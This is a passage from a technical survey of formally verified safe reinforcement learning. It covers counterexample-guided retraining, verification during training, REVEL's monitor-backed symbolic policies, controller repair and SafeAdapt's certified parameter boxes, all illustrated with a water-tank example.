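| MountainCar: mean return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

On CartPole, counterexamples mainly reduced the number of rounds needed. The mean depth reached 85.1 steps after two rounds with them and took ten rounds to get that far without them. Ordinary retraining and the acceptance rule alone produced most of the measured improvement, adding about 21 steps compared with 29 for the full method. The true difference may be larger, because the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs with counterexamples and in 26 of the runs without them, so many of the final depths are only lower bounds.

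Retraining lowered the return from 496 to 423. König and colleagues suggest that this happened because retraining episodes stop at step 200, while the return counts 500 steps. A policy could learn to balance the pole for 200 steps while the cart drifts towards the end of its track. The median return after retraining was 492, so most policies lost little and a few lost a great deal. An acceptance rule that required a minimum return would have rejected those few.

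The MountainCar results are stronger, and the return rose there. The versions with and without counterexamples both produced a complete proof in 42 of the 60 paired runs. Only the version with counterexamples did so in another 11 pairs, and only the version without them in 4. The advantage is modest, and all the runs started from six distinct policies. Most of the counterexamples were genuine. In a separate check with coarser start regions, 98.6% of the regions without a proof contained a real episode that missed the goal. But the requirement was to reach a hilltop in time, which tests performance rather than safety. On the task with unsafe states, no policy has a proof for the full 200 steps.

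### High return and weak proofs

A policy can fail in rare cases with almost no effect on its average return. For the CartPole tree that failed from 12 of 100 million sampled start states, the failures would lower the average by only 0.00006, even if each one lost all 500 points.

Ranking the six near-perfect policies by return also did not order them by safety, and the verifier could prove one of them safe for only 27 steps. All six passed a check over 10 steps, the horizon used in earlier work on such trees, so a proof over a short horizon can be as misleading as a high average return.

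A failure rate of 12 in 100 million would satisfy many probabilistic requirements, but it applies only to the distribution of start states in the test. If the agent starts more often in the small region that causes the failures, the rate can rise sharply without any change to the policy.

The same gap between sampled and proven safety appears with neural networks. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) tested five existing safe-learning methods on keeping a car in its lane. All five stayed safe for 500 steps from at least 99.9% of 10 million sampled starts, but a verifier could prove safety from every start for only 7 or 8 steps. Over-approximation explains some of the difference but not all of it, because each method failed from at least one sampled start.

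### Training towards a proof

Wu and colleagues include the verifier in the training objective. Their program adds a penalty that grows as the computed set of reachable states extends further into the unsafe region. The penalty has a gradient, so training can adjust the network to make the proof succeed. The program first trains for safety over one step, then two, and so on, and stores regions that came close to a violation so that later training does not undo earlier progress. If safety remains unproven from some start states, it trains separate copies of the policy for them and records which copy to use from each start state.

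With this method, Wu and colleagues proved a lane-keeping policy safe for 80 steps from every start state. Its average reward was 214, compared with 383 for the best of the other methods. On a task where a vehicle had to avoid moving obstacles, they used two copies of the policy to reach 50 verified steps and also got the highest reward, so requiring a proof doesn't always reduce reward. On their hardest task, flying a drone in three dimensions, the proof covered only 15 steps. All these proofs apply to a neural-network model of the dynamics, not the real system.

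In *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024) search for the strictest version of the requirement that the current policy satisfies, because a "pass" or "fail" verdict gives little guidance when every early candidate fails. For the tank at θ = 9.2, the lowest ceiling a verifier can prove is 10.5 metres, which is 0.5 above the rim. At θ = 8.9 it is 10.2. Both policies fail, but the smaller gap shows that training is moving in the right direction. Their tool, Reintrainer, uses such gaps to set the size of the penalties in the next round. The researchers report that it achieved higher reward and better compliance on six control tasks than an earlier loop of training and verification.

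### Networks that see only cells

*Learning on Abstract Domains* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) makes a neural network easier to verify by changing its input. The network receives the lower and upper bounds of the current grid cell instead of the exact state, so it must choose the same action everywhere in a cell. The verifier can then look up one action per cell and compute the possible next cells with interval arithmetic, which avoids the difficult task of analyzing the network's interior.

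In the tank example, a network that receives only the 2-metre cell as input cannot have a threshold of 8.5 metres. It must either fill throughout the "very high" cell or drain throughout it. This prevents the false rejection, but it also rules out the policy that gained the extra half metre.

Jin and colleagues abstract the state and guarantee that the checked property holds for every real path from the chosen start cells, without a time limit. The proof requires the verifier to finish exploring the reachable cells. This took 2 seconds and about 1,100 cells for a pendulum, and about 20 minutes and 1.3 million cells for a version of the mountain car. On CartPole and a line of four cars, the program reached its limit of 10 million cells after 4 and 6 hours, respectively. It had found no violation but had not examined every reachable cell, so neither task has a proof. The start regions were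 also small. The mountain car started within a range of 0.0001, compared with 0.2 in VESPA's tests.

Trainify, a tool from 2022, adjusts the cell width during training, whereas Jin and colleagues chose it by hand. According to König and colleagues, Trainify trains and verifies a network on a coarse set of cells, divides the cells where the constraint fails, and trains again. The guarantee is the same kind as before and also depends on known dynamics.

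Suppose the tool halves a cell whenever the check fails, and the network always fills the tank as high as its cells allow. At first, the network fills at every level in the cell from 8 to 10 metres, and the policy fails the check. After one split, it fills up to 9 metres, which can still overflow the tank. After another, it fills only up to 8.5 metres and passes. Further splits could raise this threshold to 8.625 metres, but the tool stops splitting once the policy passes.

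When verification finds a counterexample, Trainify divides the state space more finely around the failure, while VESPA trains the policy more near it. The tank at θ = 8.5 needed only a finer division, but at θ = 9.2 it needed a different policy. A verifier that can distinguish spurious counterexamples from real ones can therefore be used to decide whether to refine the abstraction or retrain the policy.

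### Counterexamples without a known model

All these verifiers need a model of the dynamics. *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (Ji and Filieri, 2023) estimates one from the agent's exploration. A program groups the visited states into boxes. Every visited unsafe state must lie in a box marked unsafe, but a small share of the visited safe states may too. The program estimates the transition probabilities between boxes from how often each transition occurred.

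If violations become too frequent, exploration stops. A model checker then finds a smallest part of the abstract model that is enough to break the safety limit. The agent practises in a simulation of that part, built from recorded transitions, and receives a penalty whenever it reaches an unsafe state. Then it returns to the real environment.

| Task | Safe share, ordinary learning | Safe share, with counterexamples |
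|---|---|---|
| Grid with two goals | 0.299 | 0.572 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.339 | 0.443 |
| Grid with continuous positions | 0.548 | 0.687 |
| Mars rover | 0.681 | 0.775 |

Ji and Filieri report an average improvement of 40.3%, which is the relative rise in the safe share. Violations fell by about 29% on average. On the Mars rover task, the reward also fell, from 0.947 to 0.86.

The method is guaranteed in theory to converge eventually to a policy that has the highest reward and meets the safety limit, if such a policy exists. This guarantee does not cover individual updates, and the method does not block actions or prove that a policy is safe. The abstract model also contains only dangers that the agent has already encountered, so the first overflow has to happen before the program can learn from it.

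### Changing only the cells that fail

Retraining on counterexamples can damage parts of the policy that worked. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by editing the policy directly. Its program, ReachECO, handles controllers that assign one action to each cell of a grid. When the proof fails, ReachECO looks for another action in the failing cell. If none works, it moves one step back in time and looks for an action there that keeps the system safe for one step longer. A solver then picks a single action for every affected cell so that the repairs are compatible.

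In the tank with the jamming valve, no action is safe in the "very high" cell. For a policy that fills below 8 metres, the program therefore has to work back to the "high" cell and replace filling with draining there, which is the only change needed.

Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always stops, possibly without a repair, and that any policy it returns as repaired is safe for the verified horizon. On a cruise-control task, it repaired all five test controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time. When it was given in advance the states from which a collision was unavoidable, it changed 8.2% of the cells, whereas retraining the same kind of controller on counterexamples changed 96.9%. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861.

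A simulated car showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 test runs but failed the proof after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the car then passed. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the original failure was real or a result of over-approximation, but the change was so small that it may not be worth finding out. The search takes much more computation when the program has to go many steps back. The tests covered only systems with few variables.

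### Rejection comes after the training steps

Rejecting a candidate keeps it out of service, but it has already acted during training. To produce the tank policy with θ = 9.2, the program may have run thresholds of 8.8, 8.9 and 9.0 to collect experience, and any of them can overflow the tank. VESPA increases this risk by design, since it starts half of its retraining episodes where the current policy is likely to fail. This is harmless in a simulator, but on real equipment it would mean filling the tank to 9 metres and handing control to a policy that might overflow it.

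An engineer could instead verify the policy after every batch of experience and collect the next batch only with a policy that has passed. On CartPole, each round of retraining passes through at least 27 intermediate policies, and one verification takes about three minutes, so the checks would add more than an hour per round. The proof would also cover only the policy's preferred actions, while PPO tries random ones too. To keep training itself safe, a method has to control the actions the agent takes while it learns. REVEL, a 2020 algorithm, does this using a symbolic policy that a program can verify.

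## Projecting updates onto symbolic policies that can be verified

In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) found that verifying a neural network after every update was far too slow. The best verifiers of the time could not verify even one of the networks they tested within half an hour. Earlier methods with worst-case guarantees built a safe policy and a monitor before training and never changed them. These methods worked only with simple, finite sets of actions, and a fixed monitor can keep blocking good actions however much the agent has learned.

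Anderson and colleagues' algorithm, REVEL, makes verification during training easier by pairing the network with a simple symbolic policy and verifying only the symbolic policy. REVEL replaces this policy as the network improves. Anderson and colleagues describe it as the first method to combine deep networks and policy gradients with formally verified exploration.

### A network with a verified substitute

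A REVEL policy has three parts: a neural network f, a symbolic policy g, and a set of states φ that is an inductive invariant for g. A worst-case model P# gives every state that could follow a state s and an action a. The combined policy is

h(s) = f(s) if P#(s, f(s)) ⊆ φ, and g(s) otherwise

The condition is the monitor. It lets the network act only if every possible next state lies in φ.

REVEL works with continuous actions, so suppose the tank's pump can raise or lower the level by any amount up to 2 metres per step, with the same disturbance of up to 0.3 metres. Let the symbolic policy move the level a fifth of the way towards a target m:

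g(x) = 0.2 (m − x)

With m = 5, applying g at any legal level gives a next level between 0.7 and 9.3 metres, so φ can be the whole range from 0 to 10. Suppose the level is 9.5 metres. If the network's action adds 0.2 metres, the next level will be between 9.4 and 10, and the monitor allows the action. If the action adds 0.3 metres, the next level could reach 10.1, so the monitor uses g instead, which lowers the level by 0.9 metres.

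The proof of safety is short. Suppose the current state is in φ. If the network's action passes the check, the next state is in φ. If it fails, g acts, and g cannot leave φ. The next state is therefore in φ either way, so the agent never reaches an unsafe state. The argument assumes nothing about f, which could be an untrained network with random parameters. (In their experiments, Anderson and colleagues used a version of the guarantee that covers a fixed number of steps.)

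### Lift, update and project

REVEL takes its training cycle from PROPEL, which Verma, Le and colleagues developed for policies written as short programs (*Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). Computing a gradient for a program is hard, so PROPEL improves a neural network by gradient steps and then fits a program to the result. This is a form of mirror descent, which takes a gradient step in a large space and then projects the result to the nearest point in a smaller, permitted space. PROPEL adds the network's output to the program's, which would let the network turn a safe action into an unsafe one. REVEL instead switches between the network and the program.

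Each round of REVEL has three steps:

1. **Lift.** Train the network f to copy the symbolic policy g.
2. **Update.** Improve f by gradient steps, leaving g and φ unchanged.
3. **Project.** Find a new symbolic policy that behaves as much like the combined policy as possible, and prove it safe with a new invariant.

The lift step is safe even if the copy is poor, because the proof does not depend on f. A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper, worried that a poor copy could make the step unsafe, but later reported that the discussion had resolved this concern. The update step is safe for the same reason, after any number of gradient steps. The proof also covers random exploration, provided that the monitor checks the action after the randomness is added.

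Only projection needs a new proof, because it replaces the g and φ that the old proof depended on. The program accepts a new pair only after proving it safe, so the argument above applies to the new combined policy. The switch should happen between episodes, because in the middle of one the current state could be inside the old invariant but outside the new one.

In the tank, φ already contains every legal level, so a better g would not give the network any more freedom. In other systems, φ depends on g. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. If g brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 100 metres to stop, and the monitor has to intervene before the car gets closer than that. If the network has learned to brake twice as hard and g copies it, the limit falls to 50 metres. But projection selects the g that most closely imitates the network,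 which may not be the one with the largest invariant, so a new g does not always give the network more freedom.

### Copying the network inside verified intervals

The symbolic policies in REVEL are piecewise linear. Linear conditions divide the state space into regions, which are symbolic states. In each region, the action is a linear function of the state rather than fixed.

To project, the program picks a region and cuts it in two with a plane. It fits a new linear function in each half and keeps the result if the whole policy now imitates the combined policy better than the best version so far. After a fixed number of cuts, it returns the best version with an invariant.

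The new functions also have to be safe. Computing the set of all safe parameters in advance is intractable, so the program works with a small box of parameters at a time:

1. Start with a box around the current parameters that is larger than one gradient step.
2. Search the box for unsafe policies and trim it to exclude them, until abstract interpretation proves that every policy in the box is safe.
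3. Take a gradient step towards the network's behaviour. If the step leaves the box, move the parameters to the nearest point inside it.
4. Compute a new box around the new parameters and repeat.

*Neurosymbolic Approaches to Safe Machine Learning* (Anderson, 2023) describes the verified boxes as a "thin tube" around the path the parameters take. If a box contains the whole gradient step, the safety requirement does not restrict that step.

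Suppose the tank's network has learned to keep the level near 9.6 metres. Below 7.6 metres it adds the maximum of 2 metres, and above that it moves the level directly to 9.6. The symbolic policy starts with a target of m = 8, and each gradient step would raise m by 0.3. The first box, from 7.6 to 8.4, passes the check, so m moves to 8.3. The next box, from 7.9 to 8.7, contains unsafe targets. With m = 8.6, for example, a full tank could reach 10.02 metres. The program trims the box to 7.9–8.5, so the next step stops at 8.5 instead of 8.6.

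That is the highest safe target for a policy with this slope, and it is more than a metre below the network's. Splitting the policy at a water level of 7.6 metres removes this limit. The lower piece can add 2 metres and the upper piece can add 9.6 − x, which reproduces the network exactly and never lets the level exceed 9.9. A sampled split would rarely fall exactly at 7.6, so in practice the copy would be approximate.

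A poor copy matters because the next lift step trains the network to imitate the new g. In the algorithm as Anderson and colleagues write it, the network then loses anything it learned that g cannot express. With the single linear piece, the tank's network would go back to a target of 8.5 and have to relearn the rest.

### A bound on the lost return

Anderson and colleagues also prove a bound on regret, the return lost by comparison with the best safe symbolic policy g*. If g₁ to g_T are the symbolic policies from T rounds, then

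J(g*) − E[ (1/T) Σ J(g_t) ] = O( σ √(1/T + ε) + β + L ζ )

Here σ² is the variance of the gradient estimates, ε the error of the projection, β the bias from sampling, L a limit on how quickly the gradient changes, and ζ an upper limit on the probability that g has to take over at a given step. More rounds shrink only the 1/T term. In the experiments, the program computed five new symbolic policies per run. With T = 5, the first term is still at least 45% of its value for a single round with perfect projection.

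The bound applies to the average symbolic policy, whereas REVEL returns the combined one. It also relies on strong assumptions, including that the combined policies form a vector space of bounded size. Taken literally, this is impossible, because a vector space contains every multiple of each policy. Assuming a bounded convex set within such a space would avoid the contradiction.

The convexity assumption is a more serious problem. The theorem assumes that a policy halfway between two others earns at least the average of their returns. This is false in one of the paper's own tasks, where a robot can go round either side of an obstacle between its start and its goal. A policy halfway between those two routes drives straight at the obstacle. That policy is also unsafe, so the set of safe policies is not convex either, although mirror descent requires it to be. Verma and colleagues point out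 that their analysis uses convexity to keep errors from accumulating over the rounds. For neural policies, then, the bound shows which errors matter but does not guarantee a return.

The printed proof also has a gap. It bounds the gradient error by a constant plus a term proportional to ζ, then drops the constant, which does not shrink with ζ. The 2023 thesis has the same gap. It is easy to close, because the exact and approximate gradients differ only when g takes over. The proof already treats each step's contribution as bounded, so the error is at most ζ times that bound.

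The dependence on ζ arises because the network's output has no effect when g is in control, so the gradient carries no information about how to improve the network. The network can still learn from the interventions indirectly, since the next g imitates the combined policy and the next network starts as a copy of g. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) accordingly groups REVEL with methods that feed a shield's interventions back into training.

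One NeurIPS reviewer asked how often the network was in control. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) later measured this on five tasks after training, in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. On four of them, g took over at most 4 times per episode on average. On the task with the obstacle in the way, it took over an average of 33.8 times in episodes of at most 200 steps, or in at least 17% of steps, with a standard deviation of 30.3 between training runs.

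None of these problems affects safety, because the safety proof does not use convexity or any limit on ζ.

### Computing cost

Replacing g is expensive. The table gives the training time for seven of the ten tasks in the 2020 paper.

| Task | Network updates, minutes | Symbolic policy updates, minutes | Share spent on symbolic policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 18 | 1 | 4.9% |
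| Pendulum | 22 | 2 | 8.0% |
| Mountain car | 32 | 89 | 73.7% |
| Road with a speed limit, one dimension | 16 | 157 | 90.8% |
| Same road task, two dimensions | 17 | 325 | 95.1% |
| Same in two dimensions, with noise | 16 | 425 | 96.5% |
| Robot with an obstacle to one side | 72 | 464 | 86.5% |

Computing new symbolic policies took 87% of the time on average across the eight tasks other than cruise control and the pendulum. Anderson and colleagues attribute the two exceptions to those tasks' relatively simple safety properties. Adding a second dimension to the road task doubled the time for the symbolic policy but barely changed the time for the network.

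Each run computed five new policies, and each policy took about an hour and a half on the slowest tasks. That is longer than the half hour in which the verifiers had failed on a single network, although each new policy involves many separate proofs. REVEL is practical mainly because it needs so few of these computations. The network can change as often as training requires between them.

Keeping the symbolic policy fixed would avoid the extra training time. On the eight slower tasks, updating the policy made training take 4 to 28 times as long, and REVEL outperformed a fixed policy on four of the ten tasks. For a system like the simple tank, where φ already contains every legal state, the extra time would probably be hard to justify.

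### The model and the first safe policy

REVEL needs a worst-case model of the system and a symbolic policy that is already safe before training starts. Anderson and colleagues built both by hand for each task.

The verifier needs a piecewise-linear model, so upper and lower linear bounds replace the curved functions. Between 0 and 90 degrees, for example, sin x lies between the lines 2x/π and x, with x in radians. At 45 degrees, these give a range of 0.5 to 0.79, while the true value is 0.71. The extra width can make the verifier reject safe policies.

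The monitor relies on the model as well as the proof. If the tank's actual disturbance can reach 0.5 metres, the monitor will approve actions that take the level to 10.2. Training makes such an error more likely to matter because, when a fuller tank earns more reward, the network learns to operate at the limit of what the monitor allows, with no margin for error in the model.

Several NeurIPS reviewers questioned whether a worst-case model would be available for real problems. Banerjee and colleagues compared REVEL with other methods only on tasks with stationary surroundings, because such a model is hard to write for moving obstacles. One reviewer also asked whether piecewise-linear policies would need too many regions in high dimensions. In his thesis, Anderson acknowledges that REVEL scales poorly to complex environments.

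The first symbolic policy has to be safe but need not perform well. For the tank, a target of 5 metres is enough. But REVEL cannot start if nobody knows a safe policy for the system.

### What has to stay in place at deployment

REVEL never certifies the network alone. After training, the network may still choose actions that would overflow the tank, and the agent is safe only because the monitor catches them. Anyone who deploys the network must therefore also deploy g, φ and the monitor. König and colleagues say this is the main difference from their own approach, which verifies the learned policy itself.

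For the tank, the monitor takes little computation. It adds the network's action to the current level and checks that the result is between 0.3 and 9.7 metres. Another option is to deploy g alone, which has its own proof and needs no monitor, but this gives up whatever the network does better than g.

### What has followed

Anderson's thesis addresses the need for a hand-built model with a second algorithm, SPICE. It learns a model during training and uses it to work out which sequences of actions are safe over the next few steps. In the thesis's example, a car is travelling at 0.9 and must not exceed 1. An acceleration a changes its speed by 0.1a, and noise can add up to 0.01 per step. Over two steps, the accelerations have to satisfy

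a₀ ≤ 0.9 and a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.8

SPICE then takes the safe action closest to the one the network chose. Because it learns the model from data, it guarantees safety only with high probability.

*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) verifies the network itself during training. At every iteration, a fast but approximate method computes bounds on the reachable states. As in the work of Wu and colleagues, the bounds have a gradient, so training can penalise those that overlap an obstacle. For a simulated wheeled vehicle, also penalising the size of the bounds made them much tighter and barely changed the vehicle's behaviour. With a small network, the researchers proved that the vehicle would avoid two obstacles and reach its goal within 24 steps.

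Verification at every iteration is therefore feasible, at least for small networks with known dynamics. But a penalty does not guarantee safety. The networks produced during training can be unsafe, and Chaudhury and colleagues acknowledge that the final one may be too. REVEL gives a stronger guarantee during training.

Kresse and colleagues repair controllers that are trained by gradient descent but can also be written exactly as Boolean circuits. A verifier can check these circuits directly, so no separate symbolic policy is needed. A controller that passes needs no monitor within the time horizon its proof covers, but their procedure starts only after training has finished.

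REVEL's projection step offers another way to avoid using the monitor. It restricts the parameters of a small linear policy to a box in which every policy is safe. Anisimov and colleagues do the same with the parameters of a whole network.

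## Restricting updates to a certified region of network parameters

REVEL computes a new box of safe parameters at every gradient step of its projection. SafeAdapt, which Anisimov and colleagues published in April 2026, computes one box around a trained network's parameters and clips every later update to stay inside it. Every policy in this certified region is safe on the network's original training task, so nobody has to verify the updated network again or monitor it at runtime.

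### How further training erases safe behaviour

Training on a new task can overwrite parameters that a network needs for an old one, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The Frozen Lake agents that fell into the old holes after learning a new layout are one example. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues found another in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), using a simulated robot arm that must not tip over a coffee mug. When the arm switched from a faucet task to a button task, violations by an agent trained with CPO rose sharply, although the rule about the mug had not changed. They rose again when the button task returned. Language models can lose trained safety behaviour in a similar way, and *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tests a training method meant to preserve it.

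Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a common remedy, subtracts a penalty from the training objective when parameters that mattered for the old task change:

penalty = (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θ* is the old parameters, Fᵢ is the estimated importance of parameter i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A strong enough reward can still outweigh the penalty. In the tank, the average reward rises by 1 for each metre added to the threshold. Starting from θ = 7.5, training settles at a safe threshold of 8.5 when λF = 1, but at an unsafe 9.5 when λF = 0.5.

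EWC also preserves unsafe behavior that the policy has already learned. In Coursey and colleagues' test of a running robot with a speed limit, EWC reduced the total cost of violations only from about 7,400 to 6,400. When they also subtracted a penalty for violations from the reward, the cost fell to 393. In the robot-arm tasks, however, the same combination succeeded only 14% of the time, compared with 88% for EWC alone.

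### Labels for unsafe actions

SafeAdapt needs a function U that labels every pair of a state s and an action a:

U(s, a) = 1 if the action can lead to an unsafe state in the next step, and 0 otherwise

Any probability above zero counts. An engineer can often write such labels without knowing the exact probabilities, for instance by labelling every move towards an adjacent hole as unsafe. The other definitions build on U:

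- A state is safety-critical if at least one of its actions has the label 1.
- The safe action set of a state contains its actions with the label 0.
- A greedy policy always takes the action to which the network gives the highest probability. It is safe if this action belongs to the safe action set in every safety-critical state.

In the tank, filling is labelled 1 (unsafe) above 8.7 metres, and draining is labelled 1 below 1.3 metres. These two ranges are the safety-critical states. Between them, both actions are safe, so the program does not need to constrain the policy there.

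The labels cover safety only one step ahead. This is enough if every safety-critical state has at least one safe action, as Anisimov and colleagues assume, because a safe action then always leads to a state that has one. The assumption fails in the tank with the jamming valve, where above 9.7 metres the disturbance can cause an overflow whatever the agent does. The deletion procedure described earlier fixes this by also ruling out actions that could lead to such a state. Anisimov and colleagues suggest a similar extension that would take the labels from a shield.

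### A smooth test for a safe choice

Whether the most likely action is safe is a yes-or-no question, so it has no useful gradient. SafeAdapt instead adds up the probabilities of all the safe actions in a state. If there are n safe actions and together they have more than n/(n + 1) of the probability, the most likely action must be safe:

1. The average probability of a safe action is more than 1/(n + 1), so the most likely safe action also has more than 1/(n + 1).
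2. The unsafe actions together have less than 1/(n + 1), so each of them has less than that.
3. The most likely safe action is therefore more likely than any unsafe one.

The test is sound, but it rejects some safe policies. Suppose three of four actions are safe and have probabilities of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.05, while the unsafe action has 0.4. The greedy choice is safe, but the policy fails the test because the safe actions' total probability is 0.6 and the test requires more than 0.75. A total below 0.5 would prove the greedy choice unsafe, because the unsafe action would then have more than half of the probability. Totals between 0.5 and 0.75 are inconclusive.

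In that inconclusive range, the safe total can rise while the choice of action gets worse. For example, if two safe actions have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 and an unsafe one has 0.40, changing these to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39 raises the safe total from 0.60 to 0.61 but makes the unsafe action the most likely. The program therefore has to keep the total above the threshold, not just increase it.

SafeAdapt reduces false rejections by sharpening the probabilities before the test. Multiplying all the network's action scores by the same number above 1 moves probability towards the top action without changing their order. Anisimov and colleagues use the smallest factor between 10 and 1,000 that lets the original policy pass. In the four-action example, a factor of 10 raises the safe total from 0.60 to about 0.90, above the threshold.

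### Bounding a network over a box of parameters

The test must hold for every network in the box, not just the original one. SafeAdapt takes its solution from *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025). The basic idea is older. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) had already described how to check whether a whole box of network weights is safe.

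The program uses interval arithmetic to compute the range of outputs the network can produce for a fixed state when each parameter can vary within a range. Multiplying an input of 2 by a weight between 0.5 and 1.5 gives a result between 1 and 3. Multiplying that result by another weight with the same range gives a result between 0.5 and 4.5. Common activation functions never decrease as their input increases, so the program can find their output range by applying them to the two ends of the input range.

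This gives a lower and an upper bound on the score of every action. The worst case combines the lowest possible scores for the safe actions with the highest possible scores for the unsafe ones. If the test holds for that combination, every network in the box chooses a safe action in that state. According to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, the calculation takes no more computation than four ordinary passes through the network.

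Part of that speed comes from describing each range by its centre and half-width when multiplying matrices of ranges. This shortcut is sound but can be loose. In the example above, it gives −0.5 to 4.5 for the second result instead of 0.5 to 4.5.

Interval arithmetic ignores relationships between neurons, just as it did between the two linked tanks. If two neurons both copy a value between 1 and 3 and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the computed range is −2 to 2, although the true result is always 0. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) gives the general formula for two linear layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂. If the inputs can vary by ±ε, the exact half-width of the output range is |W₂W₁|ε, while the layer-by-layer calculation gives |W₂||W₁|ε, which is never smaller.

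These errors grow with depth, and a change in an early layer passes through all the later ones, so the certified ranges for early layers tend to be narrow. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of a deep network can become effectively frozen.

### Finding the largest box

A box with no width is safe but allows no learning. SafeAdapt therefore looks for the largest box around the original parameters. If parameter i may move by αᵢ in either direction, the problem is

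maximise Σ log αᵢ subject to P_min(α) ≥ M/(M + 1)

P_min(α) is the lower bound on the safe total across all safety-critical states and all parameters in the box, and M is the largest number of safe actions in any of those states. Maximising the sum of the logarithms is the same as maximising the volume of the box.

The program alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the widths to increase the box's size minus a weighted penalty for violating the constraint. The second raises the penalty's weight when the box violates the constraint and lowers it when the box satisfies the constraint by a margin. Because this search can end with a box that slightly violates the constraint, the program saves boxes along the way and uses the last one that passes a separate check of the greedy actions.

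The largest box is not necessarily the most useful. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues followed one search for such boxes and found that the early boxes gave the best results on the next task, although later ones were larger. They suggest that the search widens the ranges of parameters that hardly affect the output but leaves the parameters that matter for the next task almost fixed.

In one test, a network learned to recognise one pair of handwritten digits and then another. With a box chosen only for size, its accuracy on the second pair was 0.20. Using sample data from the second pair to choose which 82.5% of the parameters to freeze raised accuracy to 0.73. Without such data, the best result from freezing parameters was about 0.39. These figures are all averages, and results varied widely between runs.

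### Clipping each update

After each gradient step, the program clips each parameter to its range in the box. It sets a value above the range to the upper end and a value below the range to the lower end. This works with any training algorithm and makes every intermediate policy safe, as well as the final one.

Suppose the tank's threshold θ is 7.5 and a step would move it to 9.2. With safe actions computed for 2-metre cells, the highest certified threshold is 8, so clipping gives θ = 8. With exact labels, clipping gives θ = 8.7. A program that only accepts or rejects candidates would reject 9.2 and keep θ at 7.5.

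SafeAdapt's box extends equally far in both directions. When centred on θ = 7.5, it runs from 7 to 8 with the 2-metre cells and from 6.3 to 8.7 with exact labels. An update to θ = 5 is safe, but the program would clip it to 7 or 6.3. The boxes in *Provably Safe Model Updates* avoid this problem because each parameter has separate lower and upper limits. Another remedy is to compute a new box after some training. With exact labels, a box centred on 6.3 would run from 3.9 to 8.7.

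### Results over ten training runs

Anisimov and colleagues compared SafeAdapt with plain fine-tuning and with EWC, using PPO for all three. Before computing the box, they trained the original policy further until it chose a safe action in every safety-critical state. In their second environment, Poisoned Apple, an agent on a 5 × 5 grid collects good apples and must avoid poisoned ones. The apples change position between the old task and the new one.

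| Measure | Plain fine-tuning | EWC | SafeAdapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake: safe choices in critical states, old task | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake: safe trajectories, old task | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake: reward, old task | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Frozen Lake: reward, new task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple: safe choices in critical states, old task | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
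| Poisoned Apple: safe trajectories, old task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple: reward, old task | 0.91 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Poisoned Apple: reward, new task | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

On Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt kept the old task safe without reducing performance on the new one. On Poisoned Apple, the other two methods lost safe behaviour only in states that their agents did not visit, so the proof made no difference to the measured trajectories. The old-task reward there fell by about half from 1.96 with every method, so an agent can still avoid every poisoned apple after an update but forget how to collect the good ones.

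The comparison with EWC depends on the strength of its penalty, which was 5,000 in both environments. A different strength might have preserved more safe behaviour, though EWC provides no proof of safety at any setting.

The researchers also tried a second Frozen Lake layout in three sizes.

| Grid | Safe choices, plain | Safe choices, EWC | Safe choices, SafeAdapt | New-task reward, SafeAdapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
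| 4 × 4 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 × 6 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 × 8 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

After plain fine-tuning, no trajectories on the old task were safe at any grid size, and after EWC only 10% to 30% were. Both methods earned the full reward of 1.00 on every new task, so SafeAdapt's restriction measurably reduced the reward only on the largest grid, where it averaged 0.88. Each run scores either 0 or 1, so ten runs cannot average 0.88, but seven successes in eight runs would round to it. This suggests that two runs are missing from the results for that grid.

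### Limits of the guarantee

SafeAdapt checks every safety-critical state in turn, so the number of states has to be finite. The grids in the experiments have at most 64 positions.

The guarantee covers only greedy choices, not PPO's random exploration. In the four-action example, sharpening lets the policy pass, but an agent that samples from the original probabilities still takes the unsafe action 40% of the time.

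The labels also describe only the old task, so the method does not stop the agent from falling into new holes while it learns a new Frozen Lake layout. The tank's old labels remain valid if the new task changes only the reward, but a larger disturbance would make some of them wrong.

Finally, the box may not contain a good policy for the new task. If the operator now wants the tank to stay near 3 metres for maintenance, no threshold between 6.3 and 8.7 will work, even though θ = 3 is safe. Anisimov and colleagues state that their theorem does not guarantee good performance on either task. A shield, by contrast, leaves the network free to learn anything but can hide that it has forgotten how to act safely.

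### Average performance and sequences of tasks

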